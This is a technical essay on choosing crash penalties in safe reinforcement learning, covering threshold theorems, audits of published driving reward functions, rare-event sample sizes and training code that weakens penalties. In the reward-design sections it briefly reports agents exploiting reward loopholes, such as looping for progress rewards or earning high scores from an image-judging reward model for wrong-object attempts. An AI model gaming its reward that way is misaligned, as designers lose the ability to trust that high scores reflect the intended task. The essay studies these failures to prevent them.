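As the chance of a random action rose from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. Its failure rate still rose, because it started next to the lava and sometimes slipped in before it could get away. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, agents using the learned penalty failed less often than agents trained with constrained methods.

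### Testing the Minmax theorem

According to the paper's theorem, any penalty above the Minmax value makes the best policy safe, whatever the task rewards are, and any penalty below it makes the best policy unsafe. If both parts were true, the formula would give the exact threshold.

The second half is false. Suppose we add a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in chain-walk with reliable actions. Rewards now range from −1 to 10, so the formula gives K = 11 × 2/1 = 22. But with K = 5, the agent gets −5 by entering the unsafe state and −1 + 10 = 9 by going to the goal. The best policy is therefore safe with K far below 22, and would be safe even with no penalty.

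The claim is also false if it means that a smaller penalty fails for at least one set of task rewards within the same limits. If every step reward lies between −1 and 10, the two steps to the goal earn at least −2, so K = 5 is enough for every such set.

The formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but not necessarily the smallest one that works. It combines the largest possible difference in reward with the smallest possible difference in safety, and there may be no pair of policies that has both.

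The formula also fails when two different policies are equally safe from every starting state, because controllability (C) is then 0 and the formula divides by zero. The theorem excludes such environments, but they include most practical tasks, since two crash-free routes around the same obstacle are enough to cause the problem. Even chain-walk has equally safe policies, because both actions have the same effect in the state next to the goal. The paper avoids the problem there by counting only two policies as relevant.

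One possible fix is to ignore pairs of equally safe policies and let C be the smallest difference in safety among the remaining pairs. The first half of the theorem still holds, because its proof compares an unsafe policy with a safer one. But C could then be tiny. If two policies differed in safety by one in a million, the formula would multiply the penalty by a million.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a later conference poster with the same title, corrects the first error by placing the Minmax penalty between a lower and an upper bound instead of equating it with the formula. In practice, it uses the more severe bound. It also states that estimating the exact penalty is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The second problem remains because the poster still assumes a controllable environment and doesn't redefine controllability.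 The abstract of *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates as a simple practical rule, without claiming that it gives an exact threshold.

Since the formulas tend to overestimate the threshold, a designer can also estimate it from below. The designer runs one good safe policy and several risky ones without a penalty, and measures their average returns and crash rates. For each risky policy, K must exceed its extra return over the safe policy divided by its extra crash rate. The largest of these ratios is a lower limit on the threshold, apart from measurement error, if no equally safe policy has a higher return than the one tested. A poor safe policy would make the estimate too high, and overlooking a risky policy could make it too low.

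### When every policy carries some risk

If every policy carries some risk, raising the penalty keeps changing what the agent will give up to reduce that risk. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) analyse this in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, for planning problems in which each action incurs a cost until the agent reaches a goal. A dead end is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal.

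Their examples show why the size of the penalty matters. Someone travelling to a concert in another city can hire an expensive business jet or take a cheaper flight and risk missing the connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper flight may be the sensible choice. For climbers on Mount Everest, a dead end means death, and the researchers treat the penalty as infinite.

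If a problem has finitely many states and actions, there is provably a finite threshold for the penalty K above which the best policies first minimise the chance of a dead end, and consider cost only when choosing among equally safe policies. Suppose one policy costs 10 and reaches a dead end 1% of the time, while another costs 1,000 and reaches one 0.99% of the time. With K above 9.9 million, the agent accepts an extra cost of 990 on every attempt to avoid an average of one dead end per 10,000 attempts.

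If the car with slipping brakes starts ten cells from the wall, the best policy at K = 1,000 is to drive four cells and then brake. With K above about 2.9 million, the best policy is to brake at once, which reduces the chance of a crash to one in ten million, but the car never makes any progress. If the car could start at any distance, there would be no threshold, because braking a cell earlier would always be slightly safer.

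An agent in Kolobov and colleagues' model can give up at any point, but it then receives the same penalty as for reaching a dead end. A penalty on crashes alone doesn't discourage an agent from doing nothing.

If K is at or below the threshold, the best policy may be much less safe. In one of their examples, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 but leads to a dead end half the time. With K = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planning program could return either. The designer therefore has to set K strictly above the threshold.

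Adjusting K doesn't always produce a chosen level of risk either. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a safe action earns nothing, and a risky action earns 1 but leads to a failure on the next step. With γ = 0.1, the agent never takes the risky action if K is above 10 and always takes it if K is below 10. At exactly 10, all mixtures of the two actions are equally good. If the designer allows a discounted failure probability of 1%, the best policy within that limit takes the risky action 10% of the time, but no value of K makes the agent prefer that mixture to all others.

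Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but they say a suitable value is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem. They used a penalty of K = 500 for 21 benchmark planning problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. In every case, the resulting policy was also optimal under their infinite-penalty criterion.

Setting K to infinity in the ordinary objective would not work, because any policy with some chance of crashing would have an expected return of minus infinity. A policy that crashes 1% of the time would score the same as one that crashes 99% of the time. Kolobov and colleagues therefore first find the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal and keep only the actions consistent with it. They then choose among those actions by the average cost of successful runs. On the benchmark problems, this method took at least ten times as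 long as planning with K = 500.

The same difficulty appears in recent work on language models. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a small model to solve problems while keeping its reasoning close to text that a larger model would assign a high probability. If the average mismatch exceeds a threshold at any point in an answer, the rest of the answer earns a penalty instead of the task reward. The paper proves that the best achievable values converge as the penalty approaches infinity. If the limiting problem has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy keeps the mismatch within the threshold with probability 1.

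The theorem depends on the finite-value condition, which holds if at least one policy with a finite return always respects the limit. If there is no such policy, every policy receives minus infinity, and the theorem provides no way to choose the least risky one. Zimmer and colleagues take this to mean that the designer has set an impossible limit. That is reasonable when the designer can relax the limit, but changing a setting can't remove a physical risk such as an avalanche.

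Their experiments use a penalty of 20 and a maximum task reward of 1. The theorem covers only a penalty that goes to infinity, so it doesn't establish that 20 is enough. If the penalty applied only once, an otherwise correct answer with less than a 1 in 21 chance of breaking the limit would still have a higher expected return than a safe answer that earned nothing.

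## Checking what crash rate the reward function accepts

The formulas for the threshold penalty start from a risk that the designer wants the agent to refuse. In practice, many designers choose a penalty that looks large and never work out which risks it rules out. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find out before training, using only the reward function and three imagined trips.

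### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The first comparison is between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a certain crash. If the reward function gives the crash a higher return, it is wrong regardless of which learning algorithm the designer uses.

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100, spread evenly over the distance, and staying parked earns 0. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 and then loses K, so its return is 50 − K. With K = 40, the crash has a return of 10, which is more than staying parked earns, so the reward function fails the test. It passes with any K above 50.

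Passing this test alone shows little about the crash rate the reward function accepts. At K = 60, a car that crashes on every trip scores below a parked car, but one that crashes on nine trips out of ten still scores above the parked car.

### The indifference point

The second comparison therefore replaces the certain crash with a gamble. Let p be the chance that a trip ends in a halfway crash, and suppose every other trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when

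(1 − p) × 100 + p × (50 − K) = 0

which gives

p = 100/(K + 50)

This is the indifference point, found by taking the previous section's formula for one risky choice and solving for p instead of K. A reward function "accepts" a crash rate if driving at that rate scores at least as high as staying parked. With K = 1,000, it accepts crashes on up to 9.5% of trips.

A rate per trip is hard to judge, so Knox and colleagues convert it to distance. At the indifference point there are (1 − p)/p = (K − 50)/100 successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers 10 km and the trip with the crash covers 5 km, so the distance per crash is

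10 × (K − 50)/100 + 5 = K/10 km

With K = 1,000, the break-even crash rate is one per 100 km, or 9.5 successful trips plus half a trip. Lowering that rate to one crash per 1,000,000 km requires K = 10,000,000.

| K | Return from a halfway crash | Accepted chance of a crash per trip | Accepted distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −50 | 67% | 10 km |
| 1,000 | −950 | 9.5% | 100 km |
| 10,000 | −9,950 | 1.0% | 1,000 km |
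| 10,000,000 | −9,999,950 | 0.001% | 1,000,000 km |

There is a quick way to see the result. The car earns 10 per kilometre, so it makes up for a penalty of K by driving K/10 km. The shortcut works only because staying parked earns 0 and the reward is proportional to distance. In general,

distance per crash = [(parked − crash)/(success − parked) + 0.5] × length of a trip

where each word stands for the return from that outcome. If staying parked costs 100 because of a penalty on each step, K = 1,000 accepts one crash per 47.5 km instead of one per 100 km.

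### Nine published reward functions

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten closely. They could score nine, because a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. These are their estimates of the returns:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|
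| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Intersections with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Original benchmark for the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving from camera images (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| City driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
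| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Knox and colleagues give −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash in their appendix. That figure is a slip, since the terms listed beside it add up to about −2,342, which also fits the indifference point they report.

Seven of the nine reward functions score the crash above staying parked. In CIRL, the penalty for hitting a vehicle is 100, but a car driving at 60 km/h receives a reward of 60 every tenth of a second, so it makes up for the penalty in less than 3 metres. In the reward function with the motion planner, the problem is instead the penalty for standing still, which is so large that the collision penalty would have to rise from 50 to more than about 3,900 before staying parked scored higher.

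The other two pass the first test but accept very high crash rates. The intersection reward accepts one crash per 0.11 km and LeTS-Drive one per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues took police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the highest rates, and multiplied them by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. None of the nine reward functions requires a crash rate below this estimate. LeTS-Drive, the strictest, accepts about 2,000 times that rate.

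The table shows that an agent that can't drive safely has almost no reason to stop driving. This doesn't mean that the best policy would crash when it could avoid crashing, since a full trip has a higher return than a crash in every row.

Several of the estimates depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues assume near-ideal driving apart from the crash, which tends to raise the return from driving and make a reward function look more tolerant of crashes. But in all seven failures, the drive that crashes scores more than 500 points higher than staying parked, and they expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall result. Real-world safety standards don't apply to the racing game, and without it, six of the remaining eight reward functions fail.

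The return from staying parked is less certain. For LeTS-Drive, it is the total penalty for sitting still until a two-minute time limit. If the car could decline the trip without penalty, staying parked would earn 0, which is more than a successful trip earns, and the reward function would favour never driving. Knox and colleagues allow the highway car to decline without penalty, since stopping on a highway would be unsafe. A designer therefore has to decide what "doing nothing" means before doing the calculation.

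All the returns are also undiscounted. Knox and colleagues regard this as the correct way to specify a task with a definite end, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting can reverse the result. If the 10 km trip takes 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the first half of the trip adds 9.9 to the return, and a penalty of 1,000 on step 500 subtracts only 6.6. The halfway crash now has a return of 3.3, so K = 1,000 fails even the first test, and K would have to exceed about 1,500 to pass. The undiscounted return describes what the designer wants, but the agent is trained to maximise the discounted one, so it is worth calculating both.

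### The other checks

The two comparisons belong to a list of eight checks. Failing any of these three others also indicates a flaw:

- The reward function includes unsafe shaping. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, as well as outcomes.
- It contains a loophole that an agent can learn to exploit, such as driving in circles to collect progress rewards repeatedly.
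- It leaves out an outcome that matters. By the researchers' own judgement, all ten reward functions did.

The last three are only warnings: counting one outcome twice, tuning the rewards by trial and error, and describing the task incompletely. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its rewards, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode.

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but they object that people can't realistically carry out some of these checks by hand, such as the search for loopholes. The objection is fair for that search, but it hardly applies to the two comparisons, which take a few lines of arithmetic.

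### Newer reward functions and newer checks

No later audit seems to have been done on the same scale, but the test is easy to apply to individual papers. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, and the episode continues after a collision. An agent that collides once and then reaches the goal earns 0.25, compared with 0 for staying put, so the reward function accepts a collision on every trip.

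*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a robot 500 for escaping from a dead end and −500 for a crash. The paper describes these rewards as large enough that safety "clearly dominates". The crash penalty does outweigh the small rewards for movement, but it is only as large as the reward for escaping. Counting only those two rewards, a robot that crashes as often as it escapes gets a total of zero.

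Abouelazm and colleagues use final rewards of 50 for reaching the goal and −25 to −50 for a collision. Counting only these rewards, driving scores higher than earning nothing as long as fewer than half of all trips end in a collision. Their agents with the added risk term collided less often than that, so these rewards would not make such an agent stop driving.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns comparisons of this kind into a score. A person ranks several outcomes, which can include gambles, and the score measures how well the reward function's ranking agrees with theirs, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). In the paper's driving example, success earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 10% chance of a crash and a 90% chance of success has an expected return of 4, so the reward function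 ranks it above staying parked. If a person prefers staying parked to the gamble but otherwise agrees with the reward function, five of the six pairs of outcomes are ranked the same way and the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the score improved their success rate at choosing reward functions that produced good policies by 41%, but the task was a small grid world about food and water. The score also gives every pair of outcomes the same weight. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so a reward function that got only one pair in the wrong order would score 0.96, even if it ranked the crash above the parked car.

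*CriticHack* (2026) provides some evidence that checks before training predict the results of training. It studies robots whose rewards come from a model that judges images. Its check runs the untrained policy, scores every attempt and flags the reward if attempts with the wrong object score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. Training on the model's reward produced more wrong-object attempts than training on the true reward in the studies that the check flagged, but not in the others.

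### Would a realistic penalty stop the agent from moving?

The obvious objection to a penalty of 10,000,000 is that an untrained agent would learn not to drive. If it crashes on half its trips, driving returns about −5,000,000 on average, while staying parked returns 0. An agent that crashes once in 1,000 trips still averages about −9,900. Driving breaks even at one crash in 100,000 trips, but an agent that has stopped driving can't practise enough to reach that rate.

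Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and point out that the agent has correctly learned that its driving isn't safe enough. They suggest either starting training from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The smaller penalties are a temporary form of reward shaping, and once they are gone, the best policy is again the one for the true reward function.

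The designer can use the indifference point to decide how fast to raise the penalty. In the 10 km example, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as K is less than ten times the number of kilometres the agent currently drives per crash. An agent that crashes every 20 km can train with K = 150. Once it crashes only every 1,000 km, K can rise to nearly 10,000. If its crash rate never falls to one per 1,000,000 km, staying parked remains the better choice under the true reward function, as the designer specified.

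The last stages would be difficult to manage this way, because low crash rates are hard to measure. An agent would have to drive about 3,000,000 km without a crash before the designer could be 95% confident that it crashes less than once per 1,000,000 km.

Knox and colleagues didn't test either suggestion, and they leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from a reward function that passes the checks. Staged training doesn't have to involve the crash penalty. *CORAL* (2026), a training scheme for simulated city driving, changes a base speed and a few other reward settings over five stages and keeps the remaining constants fixed.

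### Where an acceptable crash rate can come from

The calculation converts a penalty into a crash rate, but the designer still has to decide which rate is acceptable. Human crash records are one basis for that decision. The 2,000-fold gap in the audit implies that the drunk teenager crashes about once per 2,000 km and the sober teenager about once per 75,000 km. In the 10 km example, those rates correspond to penalties of about 20,000 and 750,000.

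Knox and colleagues treat these figures as very rough bounds on what American society tolerates, since it lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving. The records cover all kinds of road, but only crashes reported to the police. The intersection task consists of 20-metre trips across an intersection, which differ from ordinary driving, so a fair standard for it would allow more crashes per kilometre. That difference is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is even wider for the intersection reward than for LeTS-Drive.

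Another approach is to express every outcome in money. Government agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life saved. If each kilometre of driving is worth $1 to the people involved, a reward function in dollars would accept one death per 11.6 million km. If each kilometre is worth $2, it would accept twice as many deaths. Using money makes the trade-off explicit, but the accepted rate still depends on how much the trips are worth, and someone has to check whether that rate is tolerable.

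Both approaches have to account for some crashes being much worse than others. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner point out that a flat penalty gives the same penalty to a minor bump at low speed as to hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Their review describes penalties that depend on who or what the car hits, on the damage or on the speed. They consider speed more practical than damage because simulators can report damage, but it is extremely hard to calculate on a real road.

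The accepted crash rate depends on how the penalty grows with speed. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, use a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second, so the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is twice that for one at a standstill. They draw C at random between 0 and 1 to create a varied population of drivers, so some drivers receive almost no penalty for colliding. LeTS-Drive uses 1,000(v² + 0.5), which makes the penalty at 10 m/s 201 times that at a standstill. The audit assumed a crash at 1.35 m/s, the average speed in the LeTS-Drive task. For crashes at 10 m/s, the same reward function would accept one per 45 km instead of one per kilometre.

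If the penalty varies by kind of crash, the designer should calculate a separate limit for each kind. In the 10 km example, a penalty of 10,000 for a bump sets the limit at one bump per 1,000 km, and a penalty of 1,000,000,000 for hitting a pedestrian sets it at one such crash per 100,000,000 km. Each limit assumes that no other kind of crash happens. Driving scores higher than staying parked only if the expected penalties for all kinds of crash add up to less than the 10 earned per kilometre.

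### What trial-and-error tuning hides

Eight of the audited papers' research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. The practice has continued since the audit. For example, *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) describes its collision penalty as "heuristically chosen".

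This procedure tends to produce penalties that are too small. If a large K makes a beginner stop moving, the easiest fix is to lower K until it moves again. The reward function then accepts roughly a beginner's crash rate, even after the agent has improved. The training results don't show this, because the agent now drives and its return goes up.

Tuning can also fit the rewards to one particular algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested 5,196 reward functions in a grid world where an agent has to drink before it can eat. They ranked the reward functions by how well the resulting agents did the task. The ranking with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 barely correlated with the ranking at γ = 0.8, so a reward function that worked well at one setting could easily work badly at the other.

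They then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design rewards for the same task. In 53% of cases, the best policy for the submitted rewards failed to do the task properly in at least one layout of the grid. Most participants had rated how good each situation was and turned the ratings into rewards, without working out what the rewards would add up to over an episode. One participant gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. CIRL's penalty of 100 similarly looks substantial next to a reward of 60 per step, but it is small next to the 36,000 earned over a full trip.

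Watching the agent in a few test scenes may not expose such mistakes. In one scene from *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the reward function led the self-driving car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Scenes like this had been rated as easy, so a designer who tested only difficult scenes would have missed the crash.

Designers sometimes change the task to help the agent learn. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, some runs collided every time, so the researchers let the simulated arm pass through a pillar and still reach its goal. They could then compare their methods, but the change also affected which behaviour scores best.

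Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate in two cases: when the designer is adjusting shaping rewards kept separate from the true reward, and when the agent's behaviour reveals an outcome that the true reward measures wrongly. An agent staying still does not show that either case applies. A designer who lowers K to get the agent moving should record the new value as temporary, along with the distance per crash that the reward function then accepts.

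## Getting a rare, large penalty through the training algorithm

Even if a designer calculates K correctly, the agent may ignore it. The agent learns about the penalty only from crashes in its training data, which may contain none if crashes are rare. If the data does include crashes, the training code may still shrink the penalty before it affects the policy.

### How many crashes the agent has to see

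If a policy crashes in one episode in a million, the chance that a training run of 100,000 episodes contains no crash is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. In those runs, the data would be the same whether K were 0 or 1 billion. Most of the other runs contain a single crash, which makes the estimated crash rate ten times the true rate.

Let p be the crash probability. The penalty costs the agent K with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the average cost per episode is pK. An estimate of this cost from n episodes has a standard error of K√(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the standard error by the average gives the relative error:

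relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

K cancels. A larger penalty changes which policy is best, but it doesn't reduce the number of crashes the agent has to see. For p = one in a million:

| Episodes | Expected crashes | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 316% |
| 1 million | 1 | 100% |
| 100 million | 100 | 10% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1% |

Learning also requires comparing policies. If one policy crashes once in a million episodes and another crashes twice in a million, it takes about 12 million episodes of each to separate their crash rates by two standard errors.

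A larger K makes it no easier to learn about crashes, because K cancels from the relative error, but it makes the rest of the task harder to learn by adding noise to the return. With K = 10 million, the crash penalty averages 10 per episode but has a standard deviation of 10,000, so measuring the average return to within 0.1 would take about 10 billion episodes. If the task rewards alone have a standard deviation of 1, measuring their average that precisely takes only 100 episodes.

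These figures apply to a policy that already crashes rarely. An untrained driver crashes constantly and soon has enough examples to learn to brake for a wall. Crash examples become scarce later, when the agent has to improve from one crash in a thousand episodes to one in a million.

### The 2016 argument for hard constraints

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) first made the argument in this form in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, using the example of a car learning to overtake. Every episode without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, and an accident has a return of −K. As with the delivery robot, the required penalty grows as accidents get rarer, and they conclude that K must be much larger than 1/p.

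"Much larger" is a little stronger than necessary. A reckless policy can gain at most 2 over a safe one within these limits, so K = 2/p is enough if the safe policy never crashes. But their conclusion about noise holds at that size too. They prove that the variance of the return is at least

pK² − (pK + 1 − p)²

which is close to pK² when K is at least 1/p and p is small. At K = 2/p, the variance is about 4/p, or 4 billion for p = one in a billion.

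This matters for policy-gradient methods, which use sampled episodes to estimate the gradient, or how each small change to the policy would affect the return. A common way to reduce noise in this estimate is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each episode's return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this wouldn't solve the problem, because the baseline would be very hard to estimate. Even if the average were known exactly, subtracting it would leave the same gap between the return of an accident, −K, and that of an ordinary episode, near 0.

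They also point out that an agent needs 1/p episodes on average to see one accident, and conclude that any algorithm maximising expected return needs at least that many. This is true of an agent that learns only from accidents that occur at their natural rate. An agent could need fewer episodes if it also learns from near misses, or if it trains in a simulator that makes accidents more frequent.

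They solve this by taking safety out of the learning problem. A learned policy chooses goals, such as a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to give way to. A separate planner, which is not learned, then finds a path that serves those goals and obeys hard constraints, such as staying on the road and keeping away from the predicted paths of other cars. The agent can therefore avoid accidents without first experiencing one. However, this protection depends on the predictions, so a car that behaves unexpectedly can still cause a crash.

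The paper tests the design on a double merge, where cars enter from both sides and many have to cross to the other side. The researchers call this a demonstration because it used proprietary software and didn't compare the design with other methods, so it doesn't show that a large penalty would have done worse. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by the same researchers, addresses the minimum safety requirements that every self-driving car should satisfy and how to verify them.

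### Later work on rare crashes

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, extend the argument from accidents to all safety-critical events. They divide the training data into normal events, whose contributions to the gradient average out to zero, and rare critical events, which provide all the useful information. If the contributions are equally large on average in both groups, discarding the normal events reduces the variance of the gradient estimate at least in proportion to how rare the critical events are, so when one event in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

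The theorem is correct, but it removes only the noise from normal driving and doesn't add critical events. Even if every critical event contributed the same amount, the relative error would still be √((1 − p)/(np)), where p is now the share of critical events.

Liu and Feng suggest making p larger by counting near misses as critical events. They argue that crashes alone aren't enough, because the agent also needs examples of the actions that avoided a crash. They would also leave out the early part of a crash episode, before any danger arose. They consider identifying the right events an unsolved problem.

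Simulations are now large enough to contain many ordinary crashes. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), GigaFlow, a training system that uses self-play (the agent learns among copies of itself), simulates 1.6 billion km of driving in ten days. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* puts the human rate in the United States at one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. A policy that crashed at that rate for the whole GigaFlow run would have about 2,000 crashes, enough to measure its crash rate to within about 2%.

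Fatal crashes are rare even over a billion miles of driving. Liu and Feng give a human rate of about one fatality per 100 million miles, which would produce about ten over that distance. They say self-driving cars may need a rate below one per 10 billion miles, which would put the expected number below 0.1.

Simulating many crashes also measures only the simulator's crash rate. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, agents trained by self-play rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves. Their at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher among cars controlled by a different traffic model, and this rate didn't improve steadily over 100 billion training steps. The paper credits GigaFlow with reducing this problem by varying the reward weights, which produces a range of driving styles. Sisask et al. built on the same idea but trained on a single city map, and their agents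 still relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

Training in more varied situations can reduce crashes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained by self-play on 10 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 42.8% when tested in rule-based traffic. The rate was 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.8% with 50,000. Even the lowest rate is far above the human rate, so the result doesn't show that variety is enough to prevent one-in-a-million crashes.

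### Where the training code changes the penalty

When a crash occurs, several common settings can alter its effect. Some change the reward function, and others change how strongly the agent learns from the penalty.

Training code for video games often clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so that one set of learning parameters works for many games. A penalty of 1,000 then becomes a penalty of 1. In the earlier example of a 10 km trip that earns 100, suppose the car earns 0.1 on each of 1,000 steps. Clipping leaves those rewards unchanged, but a halfway crash now has a return of 50 − 1 = 49 instead of −950. Driving now scores higher than staying parked, whatever the crash rate. Further training can't correct this, because the best policy for the clipped rewards differs from the best policy for the original rewards.

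Dividing every reward by the same constant avoids that problem, but other parts of the algorithm may not shrink with the rewards. For example, many algorithms add a small bonus for varied actions to keep the agent exploring. A bonus of 0.001 per step is small compared with a driving reward of 0.1. If the designer divides all rewards by 10 million to bring K = 10 million down to 1, the driving reward becomes 0.00000001 per step, and the bonus is then 100,000 times as large as the driving reward.

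Other training code automatically divides rewards by the standard deviation of the returns so far. If that standard deviation is 5 after 10,000 returns and the first crash then occurs with K = 1 million, the standard deviation jumps to about 10,000. Rewards for ordinary driving shrink to about 1/2,000 of their previous size, and recover slowly as crash-free returns accumulate.

Gradient clipping limits the size of each update to the policy. Suppose the agent trains on batches of 1,000 episodes, and one batch in a thousand contains a crash. Each crash-free batch pushes the policy towards slightly faster driving, with a gradient of size 0.1, and the batch with the crash pushes it towards slower driving, with a gradient of size 1,000. Over 1,000 batches, the pushes towards faster driving add up to about 100, so the push towards slower driving is about ten times as large. If each gradient is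 clipped to a maximum size of 0.5, the total push towards faster driving is still about 100, but the push towards slower driving falls to 0.5. Raising K makes no difference, because the crash gradient is already at the limit.

Adam, a widely used method for applying updates, has a similar effect without an explicit limit. It divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. With the usual settings, a single huge gradient after many small ones changes a weight by only about three times the learning rate on that step, however large the gradient is. The huge gradient also raises the running measure, which shrinks later updates from ordinary driving for thousands of steps.

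Large penalties can also distort the network that estimates values, which often learns by minimising the squared error between its estimates and the observed returns. Suppose a batch contains 255 ordinary states, each with an error of 5, and one crash with an error of 1,050. The crash accounts for more than 99% of the total squared error, so almost the whole update corrects that one estimate. Because the same weights produce all the estimates, the update can also lower the estimated values of safe states that look similar to the crash state.

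Designers sometimes prevent this by using the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error but limits the influence of large ones. This can almost eliminate a rare penalty's effect on the value estimate. If a state leads to a crash 1% of the time, with a penalty of K = 1,000, and otherwise to a return of 0, its true value is −10. When the limit applies to errors above 1, the best estimate under the Huber loss is about −0.01, and raising K to 1 million doesn't change it.

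A simple test can reveal most of these problems. The designer puts an artificial crash into a batch, records the penalty's size after each processing step, and measures how much the final update changes the policy. Then the designer repeats the test with K ten times as large. If the update is the same, the training code is limiting the penalty, and raising K won't help.

### Group normalisation

Developers of language models often use the GRPO algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) describes the same formula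 for control tasks. GRPO is attractive because it needs no value network.

Suppose a group has eight attempts: four successes that earn 1, three failures that earn 0, and one crash that earns −K. With K = 1, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.696, so the crash scores (−1 − 0.375)/0.696 = −1.98. Larger penalties give these scores:

| K | Success | Failure | Crash | Gap between success and failure |
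|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.379 | 0.376 | −2.65 | 0.003 |

Raising K from 1 to 1,000 barely changes the crash's score, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. With one crash among G attempts, the score cannot fall below −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 for a group of eight. As K grows, the difference between the scores for success and ordinary failure almost disappears. Once K exceeds 4, the group's average reward is negative, so training on this group makes ordinary failures more likely.

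When crashes are rare, most groups contain none. In a group of four successes and four failures, the normalised scores are 1 and −1, a gap of 2. In a group with a crash, the crash scores only about 3 below the other attempts, however large the penalty K is. Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of success by one percentage point and adds a 0.1% chance of a crash. With K = 1,000, the shortcut adds 1 to the expected penalty and gains only 0.01, so the best policy avoids it. But in normalised scores it gains about 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and loses about 0.001 × 3 = 0.003, so training favours it.

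The distortion can also make a small penalty too strong. If the other seven attempts all earn 0, the crash scores −2.65 whether K is 1,000 or 0.001.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem and propose normalising the task reward and the crash cost separately before combining them. In the example, the crash earns no task reward, so it is one of the four attempts that score −1 on the task, while the successes score 1. The crash scores 2.65 on the crash cost, and every other attempt scores −0.38. The designer then multiplies the cost scores by a weight and subtracts them from the task scores. The gap between a success and a failure without a crash stays at 2 for any weight, and a larger weight lowers the crash's score without limit.

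This weight differs from K because the normalised crash cost is 2.65 in any group of eight with one crash, whatever K the designer calculated. To get a particular trade-off, the designer therefore has to recalculate the weight from the normalised scores. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

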